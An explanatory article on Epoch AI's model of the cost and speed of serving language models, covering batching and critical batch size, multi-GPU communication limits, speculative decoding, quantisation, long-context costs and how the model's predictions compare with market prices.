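# Epoch AI's model of the cost and speed of serving language models

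## What does the model calculate, and why does serving many users at once lower the cost?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence, published Ege Erdil's paper "Inference economics of language models" on 5 June 2025. Inference means running a language model after it has been trained. A company that does this for customers rents or owns GPUs, the processors that do nearly all of the work, and pays for them by the hour. It can arrange the GPUs to produce text more cheaply or more quickly, but beyond a certain point it can't improve one without worsening the other.

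Erdil's model takes a language model's architecture and a GPU's specifications and rental price, and calculates the lowest cost per token at each serial speed. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of a word. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that a single request receives, which is the speed a user notices while waiting for an answer. The hardware serves many users at once, so its total output may be hundreds of times larger. The results form a curve called the cost-speed frontier, which economists would call a Pareto frontier. It consists of the serving setups in which speed cannot rise without a higher cost per token.

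Chatbot users used to gain little from text generated much faster than they could read it. *Why we need more compute for inference* puts human reading speed at about 6 tokens per second, assuming 250 words per minute and 0.75 words per token. When Epoch AI announced its paper, it argued that this yardstick had become obsolete because developers now use language models in agents, programs that work through many steps on their own. An agent that generates 100,000 tokens before showing its user anything would take more than four and a half hours at reading speed, but about 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

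### How a language model serves a request

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a numerical representation of the text by large matrices of parameters, or weights, whose values are set during training. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

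The GPUs process a request in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, they can process all the input tokens in parallel because the whole input is available from the start. During decoding, they generate the output tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each output token requires a full pass through the model. To avoid repeating work, the GPUs store the attention data for earlier tokens, called "keys" and "values", in a KV cache, which they must read again for each new token. For a model with more than 500 billion parameters and the original form of attention, Pope and colleagues calculated that the cache for 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each would take up 3 terabytes, three times the size of the parameters.

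Providers seldom run a pass for one user alone. They process many requests together, and the number in one pass is the batch size.

Dense models use all of their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so its active parameters are a fraction of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's design, but Erdil assumed in a December 2024 Epoch AI newsletter that it has 16 experts, with two active for each token.

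A large model also has to run on several GPUs at once. The number that jointly run one copy is the instance size, and there are four common ways to divide the work:

- Tensor parallelism cuts each matrix into blocks, so that several GPUs work on the same layer at the same time and then combine their partial results.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU its own group of consecutive layers and hands the tokens on from one GPU to the next.
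- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the ones it needs.
- Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model, each with its own requests.

Erdil's full model covers all four. For each cost per token, it searches for the combination of batch size, instance size and parallelism that gives the highest serial speed.

### Where the model came from

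Much of the theory was in place by 2022. Pope and colleagues at Google built a simple analytical model to choose the best way to split a very large model across the company's own AI chips. They tested it on the PaLM family of language models and drew curves of cost against latency that look much like Erdil's. Their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, generated a token every 29 milliseconds on 64 chips when the batch was small. They also described the basic trade-off, which is that small batches reduce latency but waste more of the hardware, so each token costs more.

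Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, was interested in forecasting, because if AI systems come to do research and development, it matters how quickly they do it. He derived a formula for the shortest possible pass through a model spread over many GPUs. He found that a provider could finish the pass k² times faster by cutting utilisation (the share of a GPU's arithmetic capacity put to use) by a factor of k. He knew that communication delays between GPUs must eventually break this rule but left them out, whereas Erdil's model includes them.

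Erdil said he was filling a gap, the lack of a roofline model for serving language models at scale. A roofline model estimates the best performance hardware can reach by treating the slower of arithmetic and memory access as the limit. The qualifier "at scale" is necessary because *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) had already applied a roofline model to the individual layers of Llama-2-7b on a single Nvidia A6000. That kind of analysis shows whether arithmetic or memory access limits a given layer on a given card, but not what an extra ten tokens per second would cost a provider with a thousand GPUs.

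Epoch was using an internal version of the model well before publication. In December 2024, Erdil (2024) used it in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to estimate the sizes of models whose developers had not disclosed them. The paper on the model lists Epoch as Erdil's affiliation, but he had moved to a new company by the time it came out. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had launched that company, which makes training data and tests for automating work, seven weeks earlier in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*.

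### The case of one GPU

A small example from Steinhardt shows why batching lowers the cost. He considers a toy network of 16 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, on an A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU before the H100. For a single input, reading the matrices from memory takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6 microseconds, so the GPU is idle about 99.5% of the time and the customer pays about 200 times too much. With a batch of 256 inputs, the memory reads take 350 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 400. The GPU produces 256 times as much output, and each input waits only slightly longer.

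In the general case, let N be the number of parameters in a dense model and p the number of bytes per parameter (2 at 16-bit precision). Let B be the GPU's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, C its arithmetic capacity in FLOP per second, and b the batch size. Requests are short, so the KV cache is negligible.

One pass generates one token for each of the b requests. The GPU has to read every parameter once, which is pN bytes and takes pN/B seconds whether the batch holds one request or a hundred. It also has to perform 2N operations for each request, which takes 2Nb/C seconds. These two jobs can overlap, since the GPU can load the parameters of the next layer while it computes the current one. The pass therefore lasts as long as the slower job:

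token latency = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

Token latency is the time between one generated token and the next for one request, and serial speed is its inverse. If the GPU costs r dollars per second, a pass costs r times the token latency and yields b tokens:

cost per token = r × token latency / b = r × max( pN/(Bb) , 2N/C )

Inside the brackets, the memory term shrinks as the batch grows, because more users share the cost of reading the same parameters. The arithmetic term does not contain b at all. Each token needs its own 2N operations, and no amount of sharing reduces them. The two terms are equal at

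b* = pC/(2B)

This is the critical batch size, at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters. N cancels out, so for dense models the critical batch size depends on the GPU and the number format but not on the model's size.

For example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100, the Nvidia GPU on which Erdil bases most of his results, performs 10^15 FLOP per second at that precision and reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. Erdil assumes it rents for $2 an hour. The GPU takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so the critical batch size is about 303.

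| Batch size | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 206 | 2,060 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 206 | 20,600 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 606 | 103 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 1,212 | 52 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

Adding users up to a batch of 303 slows nobody's answer, because the GPU has to read the parameters on each pass anyway. The total cost stays the same, so the cost per token falls by a factor of 303. Beyond that point the GPU has no idle arithmetic capacity, and each further request adds 0.016 milliseconds to the pass for every user in the batch. At 606 requests, serial speed has halved and the provider has saved nothing, since the GPU still produces 62,500 tokens per second for $2 an hour. On these assumptions, the provider has no reason to go past b*.

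These calculations are for ideal conditions, and a real service would do worse. In his full model, Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its listed arithmetic rate and 75% of its memory bandwidth. At those rates, the example gives about 155 tokens per second, at $3.59 per million tokens for a single user and 1.3 cents at the critical batch size. The table also leaves out prefill, and its figures hold only if the provider always has enough customers. A GPU that processes only 30 requests together costs ten times as much per token as one that processes 303, however well its software runs.

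The critical batch size depends on the hardware. It is 208 for the A100, using Steinhardt's figures of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second and 1.5 terabytes per second. The H100 has faster memory, but its arithmetic speed increased by more, so a provider needs a larger batch to use the chip's full arithmetic speed; *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a roofline comparison of the two chips. Storing parameters in 8 bits halves p, but the H100 also performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so b* stays at 303 if the provider uses both.

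The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture recorded for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, the 2022 paper's lead author, also took the larger of the two times, but used the active parameters in the arithmetic term and the total parameters in the memory term. The requests in a large batch together use almost every expert, so the GPUs must read nearly all of them. This multiplies the critical batch size by the ratio of total to active parameters. Erdil's figures for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion total parameters and arithmetic equivalent to a dense model of 275 billion, would put it near 2,000 on H100s. Such a model is therefore cheap per token only for a provider with heavy traffic.

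The KV cache is a more serious complication because each request has its own, so batching doesn't reduce how much cache the GPU must read per request. Llama 3 8B leaves 64 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory free. If the caches of a large batch filled that space, the GPU would have to read all 80 gigabytes for each token, which takes about 24 milliseconds, and serial speed would fall from 206 to about 41 tokens per second. Extra users then slow everyone down well before arithmetic becomes the limit.

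Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applied the rule to newer hardware and included both prefill and the KV cache. It modeled a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, to users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Total output rises with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870. Beyond that, additional users only slow each other down, as in the bottom rows of the table. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 users, because the arithmetic of attention grows faster with the length of the text than the memory reads do.

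In the simple case without a KV cache, a single GPU involves no tradeoff between speed and cost, because a batch of 303 gives both the highest speed and the lowest price. But a single H100 running Llama 3 8B cannot give each customer more than 206 tokens per second, because it cannot read the parameters any faster. To exceed that speed, the provider has to divide the parameters among several GPUs, which then need time to exchange their results.

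## Why does adding GPUs eventually stop making a model faster?

If two GPUs each hold half of a model's parameters, each has half as much to read, so a forward pass should take half as long. Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* implies that a provider with eight times as many GPUs can generate text four times as fast at twice the cost per token, and can repeat this step indefinitely.

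### Steinhardt's argument

Suppose a GPU holds a square block of a matrix, m numbers on each side, and multiplies it by a batch of b inputs. This takes 2m²b operations. At two bytes per number, the GPU also moves 2m² + 4mb bytes to and from its memory and exchanges 4mb bytes with other GPUs. If m and b are both halved, each GPU does an eighth of the arithmetic, so the same total work needs eight times as many GPUs. But memory traffic and communication per GPU fall only to a quarter. If the GPUs were fully busy before, memory traffic now limits their speed, so the multiplication takes a quarter of the time and utilisation drops to one half. Eight times as many GPUs, each running for a quarter of the time, use twice as much GPU time per token.

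Steinhardt worked through an example with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a batch of 256. On four A100s, arithmetic and memory access each take roughly 6 to 7 microseconds. On 32 A100s, his formulas give about 1.7 microseconds for memory access and 0.9 for arithmetic. On 256, memory access would take 0.4 microseconds. But he estimated memory and network delays at 1 to 2 microseconds no matter how little data moves, so the rule fails before the number of GPUs reaches 256.

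He estimated that a pass through Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, would take about 0.7 milliseconds on A100s, which corresponds to about 1,400 tokens per second. The pass requires 160 multiplications in sequence, each taking 4 to 5 microseconds, including a rough allowance for delay. Providers typically serve models much more slowly than this. Erdil's explanation is that the delay grows with the number of GPUs instead of staying constant.

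### The time needed to combine results

When GPUs divide a matrix among themselves, each one computes only part of every sum. They have to add up the parts, in an operation called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication can begin. If R GPUs form a ring, the partial sums make R − 1 hops from one GPU to the next while they accumulate, and the totals make another R − 1 hops to reach every GPU. Erdil assumes about 1 microsecond per hop.

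If the provider cuts each matrix in both directions, into nearly square blocks, each all-reduce sums along only one row or column of the GPU grid. In an instance of G GPUs, about √G take part in each all-reduce, which needs about 2(√G − 1) hops.

A standard transformer layer contains four matrix multiplications that must run one after another: one prepares the inputs to attention, one processes its output, and two make up the feed-forward block. Erdil therefore counts four all-reduces per layer. Some designs need fewer. PaLM runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, and Pope and colleagues found that the usual sequential arrangement made the 540-billion-parameter model 14% slower per token on 64 chips. A provider with few GPUs can also avoid some of the communication by splitting the matrices in only one direction. Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) count two all-reduces per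 layer in *SiFAR*, a study of all-reduces on up to eight GPUs. Pope and colleagues calculate that splitting in both directions is better above about 16 chips.

Let L be the number of layers, a the number of all-reduces per layer and t the delay per hop. With the other symbols as in the one-GPU case, the simplified model is

token latency = 2Lat(√G − 1) + max( pN/(GB) , 2Nb/(GC) )

Extra GPUs shrink both terms inside the brackets equally, so the critical batch size b* does not change. At that batch size the two terms are equal. Write D for Lat, the delay of one hop added up over all the all-reduces in a pass, and M for pN/B, the time one GPU would need to read all the parameters. Then

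token latency = 2D(√G − 1) + M/G

The communication term rises with G and the reading term falls. To find the fastest instance size, set the derivative with respect to G to zero:

D/√G = M/G², which gives G* = (M/D)^(2/3)

Putting G* back into the equation gives the lowest latency the model allows:

minimum token latency = 3 D^(2/3) M^(1/3) − 2D

If M is smaller than D, a single GPU is fastest.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so D is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 320 microseconds. At 16 bits, its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which one H100 would take 42.4 milliseconds to read. Latency is therefore lowest with about 26 GPUs, at about 4.3 milliseconds. Erdil gives the top speed as 234 tokens per second.

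| GPUs | Communication (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per token (one GPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 194 | 7.8 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 | 59 |

The one-GPU row is hypothetical because 140 gigabytes do not fit in an H100's memory. Going from 8 GPUs to 16 raises the speed by 42%, but going from 16 to 26 adds only 7%. Each GPU beyond 26 makes the service slower as well as more expensive. One H100 can serve Llama 3 8B at 206 tokens per second, and the same formula gives 966 on 11 GPUs.

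There is an optimum even without Erdil's assumption that the delay grows as √G. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) presents a separate model, built at Dell, in which the delay grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, and it also has a best number of GPUs for tensor parallelism. The optimal number of GPUs does change with the delay term. With the Dell model's term, two all-reduces per layer and 1 microsecond per step, the optimum for Llama 3 70B would be about 16 GPUs, at just under 200 tokens per second. In the paper's measurements, communication took up 30–40% of decoding time.

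### Two rules of thumb

For large models, M is much greater than D, and the minimum latency is roughly 3 D^(2/3) M^(1/3). Since D is proportional to the number of layers, depth slows a model more than width does. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum latency, while doubling the width of every layer raises it by only 59%, even though that quadruples the parameters.

Expressing latency in terms of model size alone requires an assumption about how depth grows with size. Erdil took the number of layers to be proportional to N^(1/4), which roughly matches a family of dense models that DeepMind trained in 2022. D^(2/3) then contributes N^(1/6) and M^(1/3) contributes N^(1/3), so latency grows as N^(1/2). A model with four times the parameters therefore runs at half the speed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the exponent for depth in the same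 models at about 0.27, which barely changes the result. It also notes that the DeepMind researchers did not test whether this was the best way to choose depth. If shallower large models work as well, developers could avoid part of the slowdown.

Erdil checked the rule against the lowest latencies that Pope and colleagues achieved in 2022: about 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33. If latency were proportional to size, the largest model would have needed 270 milliseconds. Pope and colleagues had already noticed an approximately square-root relationship in their data, so the derivation's contribution is to explain it. These latencies come from a chart and are approximate. For the largest model, the text of the 2022 paper gives 28.5 milliseconds with 8-bit parameters and 36.9 with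 16-bit ones. Erdil cautioned against making too much of the agreement, because he left out several effects that should make large models even slower, and other effects seem to cancel them out.

The other rule is that speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, because M is inversely proportional to bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore gives only about 26% more speed. Halving the delay per hop helps more. In the Llama 3 70B example, where the approximation isn't exact, doubling the bandwidth raises the top speed from 235 to 308 tokens per second, while halving the delay raises it to 362. But delay is the hardware measure that Epoch AI found had improved most slowly since 2017.

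Groq, a company that makes its own inference chips, offers a rough test. Its chips keep parameters in on-chip memory with up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times the H100's 3.3. If speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, Groq should be about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, which measures commercial AI services, Groq was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using Nvidia hardware. This is strong evidence against speed being proportional to bandwidth, but it only weakly supports the exact exponent. Groq's chips hold only about 230 megabytes each, so a model has to be spread over a long pipeline of them, and the comparison works only if their communication delays resemble Nvidia's. Erdil gave no figures for Groq's delays.

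### Why real speed costs more than this

In the table, the fastest setup costs 2.6 times as much per token as the cheapest. The ratio is 3 − 2/√G*, so it stays below three however large the model is. Erdil called this limit unrealistic because actual services can pay far more than that for speed. The error comes from assuming that the network has a delay but unlimited bandwidth, so that GPUs can exchange the results of 300 requests as quickly as those of one.

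The amount of data in an all-reduce grows in proportion to the batch. In Erdil's example, a server with eight H100s runs a model 10,000 numbers wide with a batch of 100 per GPU, and sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. Over 80 layers with four all-reduces each, that would add 5 milliseconds per token, more than the minimum latency calculated above for Llama 3 70B.

Users can't share this time the way they share the time spent reading parameters. To go faster, a provider has to use batches smaller than the critical size, which raises the cost per token well past the factor of three.

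### The full model

Erdil's full model keeps the same structure but fills in each term:

token latency = network and kernel time + max( bytes read / (GB) , total FLOP / (GC) )

The GPUs spend some time communicating and starting kernels, which are programs that run on a GPU, and they do nothing else during that time. Starting a kernel takes about 4 microseconds. They then take as long as the slower of memory access and arithmetic.

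The bytes read now include the KV cache, and the FLOP total includes the arithmetic of attention, both of which grow with the length of the text. Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so the caches for 43 requests of 10,000 tokens each are together as large as the model. At around 53,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do.

For mixture-of-experts models, the number of bytes read also depends on which experts the batch happens to need. If each token uses one in s of the experts, chosen at random, the expected share of experts that a batch of b tokens uses is

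1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has s = 8. The GPUs then read an eighth of the experts for a single request, 66% for a batch of 8 and 99% for a batch of 32. At s = 32, they read only 64% for a batch of 32. Small batches are therefore less wasteful for sparse models than for dense ones, since the GPUs can skip experts that no request in the batch uses. The formula doesn't hold exactly for models in which some experts are always active, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model.

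For the communication delay, Erdil replaced his round 1 microsecond per hop with constants from NCCL, Nvidia's software library for exchanging data between GPUs. For G GPUs spread over n servers, an all-reduce takes

6.8 + 1.2(√(G/n) − 1) + 10 log₂(√n) microseconds

before any time for sending the data itself. This comes to 9 microseconds within one server of eight GPUs, 14 across two servers and 19 across four. The simplified model gives 3.7, 6 and 9.3. Bandwidth drops at the edge of the server too, from 450 gigabytes per second to 50 for each H100.

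Erdil assumes that none of this communication overlaps with memory reads or arithmetic. GPUs could start work on the first part of a result before the rest arrives, but this would require splitting the all-reduce into several steps, each with its own delay. The assumption is still somewhat pessimistic. Pope and colleagues did overlap communication with other work on Google's chips, and with related optimisations they got about 1.4 times the performance of their starting version. GPUs could also load some of the next layer's parameters into their on-chip cache while they wait. Erdil estimates that 35 GPUs together have enough cache to hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-parameter model.

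Epoch's model must also select among the forms of parallelism. Pipeline parallelism does little for speed, because each token still passes through all the layers in turn. It reduces the number of parameters each GPU has to store, but fast services seldom run out of memory. For example, a dense model that runs faster than 41 tokens per second can't be using all of an H100's memory on every pass. Data parallelism serves more users by running separate copies of the language model, which don't need to communicate with each other.

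Expert parallelism requires much less communication between GPUs than tensor parallelism. Each token travels only to the GPUs that hold its active experts and back, so beyond a certain point extra GPUs add almost no traffic. Erdil's program therefore uses expert parallelism until each expert has its own GPU, and only then splits individual experts across GPUs. Taneja and colleagues prefer tensor parallelism for low latency. They argue that some experts receive more tokens than others, which leaves the GPUs unevenly loaded. Erdil's model omits this problem because it assumes that tokens spread evenly.

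The program draws the cost-speed frontier by going through a grid of batch sizes and instance sizes, with the possible forms of parallelism for each. It discards any setup whose parameters and KV cache don't fit in memory. It calculates the token latency and cost per token for the rest, and keeps a setup only if no other is both faster and cheaper.

### A speed limit that comes partly from software

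Two of the delays in the full model do not shrink however the provider arranges the GPUs: 4 microseconds to start a kernel and 6.8 to start an all-reduce. A model with 80 layers pays both 320 times per token:

320 × (4 + 6.8) microseconds ≈ 3.5 milliseconds

This limits the speed to about 290 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast memory and arithmetic. A provider can exceed this limit only by getting more than one token per pass. Speculative decoding does this by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the limit is about 720 tokens per second, well below the 966 that the simplified model gives.

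Better software can lower these delays. Debian's *comm_analysis.py*, a file from the PyTorch machine-learning library, lists the same 6.8 microseconds as the base delay of one NCCL algorithm and 6.6 for another. Both figures describe the performance of NCCL, one general-purpose library. When Taneja and colleagues timed a small all-reduce on eight H200s, close relatives of the H100, the best standard method took 5.11 microseconds, including 3.15 for the GPUs to confirm that the others were ready. New software cut the total to 2.44 microseconds. The researchers also ran the whole pass as a single kernel, which removes the repeated starting delays. Their 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.43 milliseconds per token before the improved all-reduce, or about 700 tokens per second. The improvement added 18.6%, which would raise the speed to about 830 tokens per second, above the limit that Erdil's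 constants imply.

*Efficient LLM Inference*, by Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research division (2025), shows how much speed depends on these delays. Their equation is nearly the same as Epoch's. It takes the longer of arithmetic time and memory access time, then adds exposed delay. But they assume that an all-reduce takes 0.2 microseconds on small groups of chips and 1.5 on large ones. With those values, the modelled speed of Llama 3 405B rises from 86 tokens per second on 8 chips to 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. They conclude that all-reduces must take around 1 microsecond, or faster memory will be wasted.

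Speed would not rise in proportion to the number of GPUs even if communication between them took no time. Taneja and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 and 1.43 on eight. When they removed the all-reduces, which ruins the output but shows how much time they take, the model ran 43% faster on eight GPUs, at about 1 millisecond per token. That is still only 2.7 times as fast as on one GPU. The researchers list delays inside each GPU and memory running below its full bandwidth among the remaining causes. Erdil's model assumes that memory runs at a fixed 75% of its full bandwidth, regardless of how many GPUs the parameters are split across.

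## What speeds and costs does it predict, and do real services match them?

Erdil's main predictions are for H100s at $2 an hour, in servers of eight, running at 70% of their quoted arithmetic rate and 75% of their quoted memory bandwidth. He assumes short contexts and always enough customers to fill a batch. The setups below use 8-bit parameters and speculative decoding. For each model, he picked the point on the cost-speed frontier that he thought customers would prefer.

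| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Batch size | Top speed at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the largest of the three but also the fastest, because only about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters are active for each token. The costs include only GPU rental, so a provider's prices would be higher.

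### Is 70 tokens per second good?

Erdil opens his paper with a hypothetical provider that serves Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on a server of eight H100s. Each user gets 70 tokens per second, and utilisation is 15%. He asks whether the provider could do better.

Each GPU produces about 1,070 tokens per second if it runs at 15% of the quoted 10^15 FLOP per second and each token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. A million tokens then cost $0.52. Without speculative decoding, the model's optimal setup for eight GPUs has a batch of 127 and generates 69 tokens per second per request at the same cost. The provider is therefore almost exactly on the model's speed-cost frontier.

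This answer depends on what the 15% is measured against. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil measures utilisation against the sustained rate, which is 70% of the quoted rate. On that basis, the provider pays $0.74 per million tokens and should be able to save 30% without losing speed.

### Speculative decoding

Even a provider on that frontier can gain from speculative decoding. A small model first writes γ tokens, one after another. The large model then checks all of them in a single pass, which takes little longer than a pass for one token as long as memory reads are the bottleneck. The provider accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the large and small models assign to it. At the first rejection, the provider discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The resulting text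 has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

Suppose the provider accepts each proposal with probability q, independently of the others. In Erdil's version, one round yields on average

V = (1 − q^γ) / (1 − q) tokens

and if a pass takes T_large for the large model and T_small for the small one,

time per token = (T_large + γ T_small) / V

With q = 0.8 and six proposals, V is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33, or about 3.7 tokens. By the square-root rule, a pass through Llama 3 8B takes about 14% as long as one through Llama 3.1 405B. A round then takes as long as 1.84 passes through the large model, so the time per token halves. Llama 3 70B gains less, because a pass through the 8B model takes about 34% as long as one through the 70B model. The best choice is four proposals, which make it about 25% faster.

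The full model gives similar results. At 16 bits, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and raises its cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. Llama 3 70B speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost. Erdil puts the gain for the 70B model at 66%, but the speeds he lists give 38%.

He took 80% as a typical acceptance rate after measuring 70% to 90% on pairs of Llama models. His formula slightly underestimates the number of tokens per pass, because when the large model accepts every proposal, it also supplies the next token in the same pass. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) gives the standard formula, which uses γ + 1 in place of γ and raises the example from 3.7 tokens to 3.95. The paper also notes that acceptance falls as the small model guesses further ahead, so assuming a constant q overestimates the number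 of tokens.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the GPUs have less to read. Erdil calculated its effect on Llama 3 70B while keeping the intermediate results at 16 bits:

| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

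Each halving of precision adds about 20% to the speed, a little less than the 26% that the cube-root rule implies. The first halving cuts the cost by 47% and the second by 38%. The gain can be larger when a smaller format lets the whole model fit on one GPU or one server.

In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) ran three models on H100s and found that 8-bit parameters raised peak output by 31% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 69% and 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. The one-GPU formula predicts that output would double, since an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. On A100s, which lack hardware for this 8-bit format, the dense Llama model ran slower with 8-bit parameters.

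### Long contexts

With long inputs, reading the KV cache can cost more than everything else. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token of context. At 100,000 tokens of context, the GPUs have to read 36 gigabytes for each new token:

36 GB / 3.3 TB per second ≈ 10.9 milliseconds of GPU time

At $2 an hour, that comes to $6.06 per million output tokens. A larger batch doesn't reduce this, and with more than seven requests in a batch, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters. The $6.06 assumes the full quoted bandwidth; at the 75% Erdil uses in his model, it would be $8.08. Speculative decoding can lower the cost because the large model checks several tokens each time it reads the cache.

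Mistral Large 2 already uses grouped-query attention, in which 12 attention heads share one set of keys and values. The GPU therefore performs 12 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads. An H100 could perform about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read that byte, so about 96% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during attention.

DeepSeek-V3 stores a single compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. Its cache takes up about 60 kilobytes per token, and the same calculation gives a cost of about $1 per million tokens. However, the compression makes attention take about four times as much arithmetic, and Erdil finds that arithmetic can become the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

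Prices don't always follow these costs. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a request of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists twice the input price and 1.5 times the output price for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

### Did Erdil fit the model to the market?

To choose one setup from each frontier, Erdil assumed that the value of a token to customers rises with its speed to some power α. Competing providers then all choose the setup that maximises

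speed^α / price

Customers would pay up to eight times as much for twice the speed at α = 3, and up to 16 times as much at α = 4. Erdil reports that he needed a value of about 3 to match the 2024 market data from Artificial Analysis. He used 3 to compare setups with and without speculative decoding, but 4 for the first table in this section and for the quantisation results.

He nevertheless concludes that the model makes accurate predictions "without having been fit to the data". That is fair for the frontier, which follows from hardware specifications and assumed efficiencies, but it isn't true of the chosen setups. The frontier only gives the price for each speed. To pick the speed a provider offers, the model uses α, which was determined from the market data.

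The tables are also inconsistent. One lists 69 tokens per second at $0.52 as the best choice for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits without speculative decoding, at α = 3. But the quantisation table gives 83 tokens per second at $0.70, which scores higher at the same α. The two tables probably come from different versions of the calculation.

In 2024, Fireworks, the fastest provider on Nvidia hardware, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for $0.20 per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for $0.90 per million. Erdil judged both speeds to be within a factor of two of the simplified model's maximum. But his own figure for the maximum speed of Llama 3 8B is 966 tokens per second, about 2.4 times what Fireworks achieved.

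The full model was at first too pessimistic. The leading provider served Llama 3 70B at a better combination of speed and price than the model's frontier allowed, even with 8-bit parameters. Erdil inferred that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, which would be enough to explain the gap. He acknowledged that providers might also have faster communication software than he had assumed. Both explanations are plausible, but agreement reached after the fact is weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction would have been.

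The square-root rule matched real speeds better. Starting from 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model, it gives 135 for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion model, and Erdil found both consistent with the speeds of leading providers. He also estimated that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens because prefill uses the hardware more efficiently, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o. By November 2026, input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Anthropic and to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list.

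### What customers pay for speed in 2026

AI companies now sell the same model at several speeds, which gives a more direct view of α. If a faster service multiplies speed by x and price by y, a customer is indifferent between the two when x^α = y, or

α = ln y / ln x

Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast and six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. The break-even α is 1.96, since 2.5 raised to that power is about six. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Reiner Pope why paying more gets users faster output, and Pope named batch size as the main reason.

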